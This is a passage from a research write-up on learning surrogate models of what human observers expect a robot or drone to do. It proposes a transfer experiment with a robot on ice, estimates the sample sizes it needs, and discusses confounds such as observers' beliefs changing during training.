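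EPS updates the agent between rounds of comparisons, so an observer can see the behaviour change after she answers. She may begin to expect the zigzag because she has been choosing it, rather than because of her beliefs about the wind. The finished surrogate would then model the expectations of someone who has spent an hour training this drone, which might differ from those of a passer-by who has never seen it.

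### An experiment on transfer

One robot in one arena would be enough to test all four kinds of change. Researchers would recruit people who think the robot slips on ice, show them pairs of clips of it driving to one goal, and ask which clip in each pair they expect more. They would train an ordinary surrogate, a surrogate whose inputs describe directions relative to the goal, and a separate reward and belief, using the same number of comparisons for each. Then they would change the start, the grip of the ice, the goal and the observers, one at a time.

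After each change, every agent would retrain its policy without new feedback. Two more agents would be added for comparison, one that pursues only the task reward and one with a new surrogate trained from scratch for the changed task. Observers would see each of the other agents paired with the task-only agent and say which behaved more as they expected. If they chose the agent with the new surrogate 80 per cent of the time and the one with the old surrogate 65 per cent of the time, reusing the old surrogate would have kept half of the advantage over chance.

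Telling a true rate of 60 per cent from chance takes about 200 independent answers. Testing three methods of reuse on each of four changes requires 12 such tests, or about 2,400 answers, plus more to correct for running multiple tests. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, 2,400 answers take under five hours of people's time in total, so collecting the final judgements is practical.

After each set of clips, the researchers should ask people whether they still think the robot slips on the ice. If people no longer think so, a poor result may come from their changed beliefs rather than from a surrogate that fails to transfer. Some of the new goals should also lie beyond the ice, because a network that had only learned to favour movement towards the goal would pass any test in which people expect a straight path.
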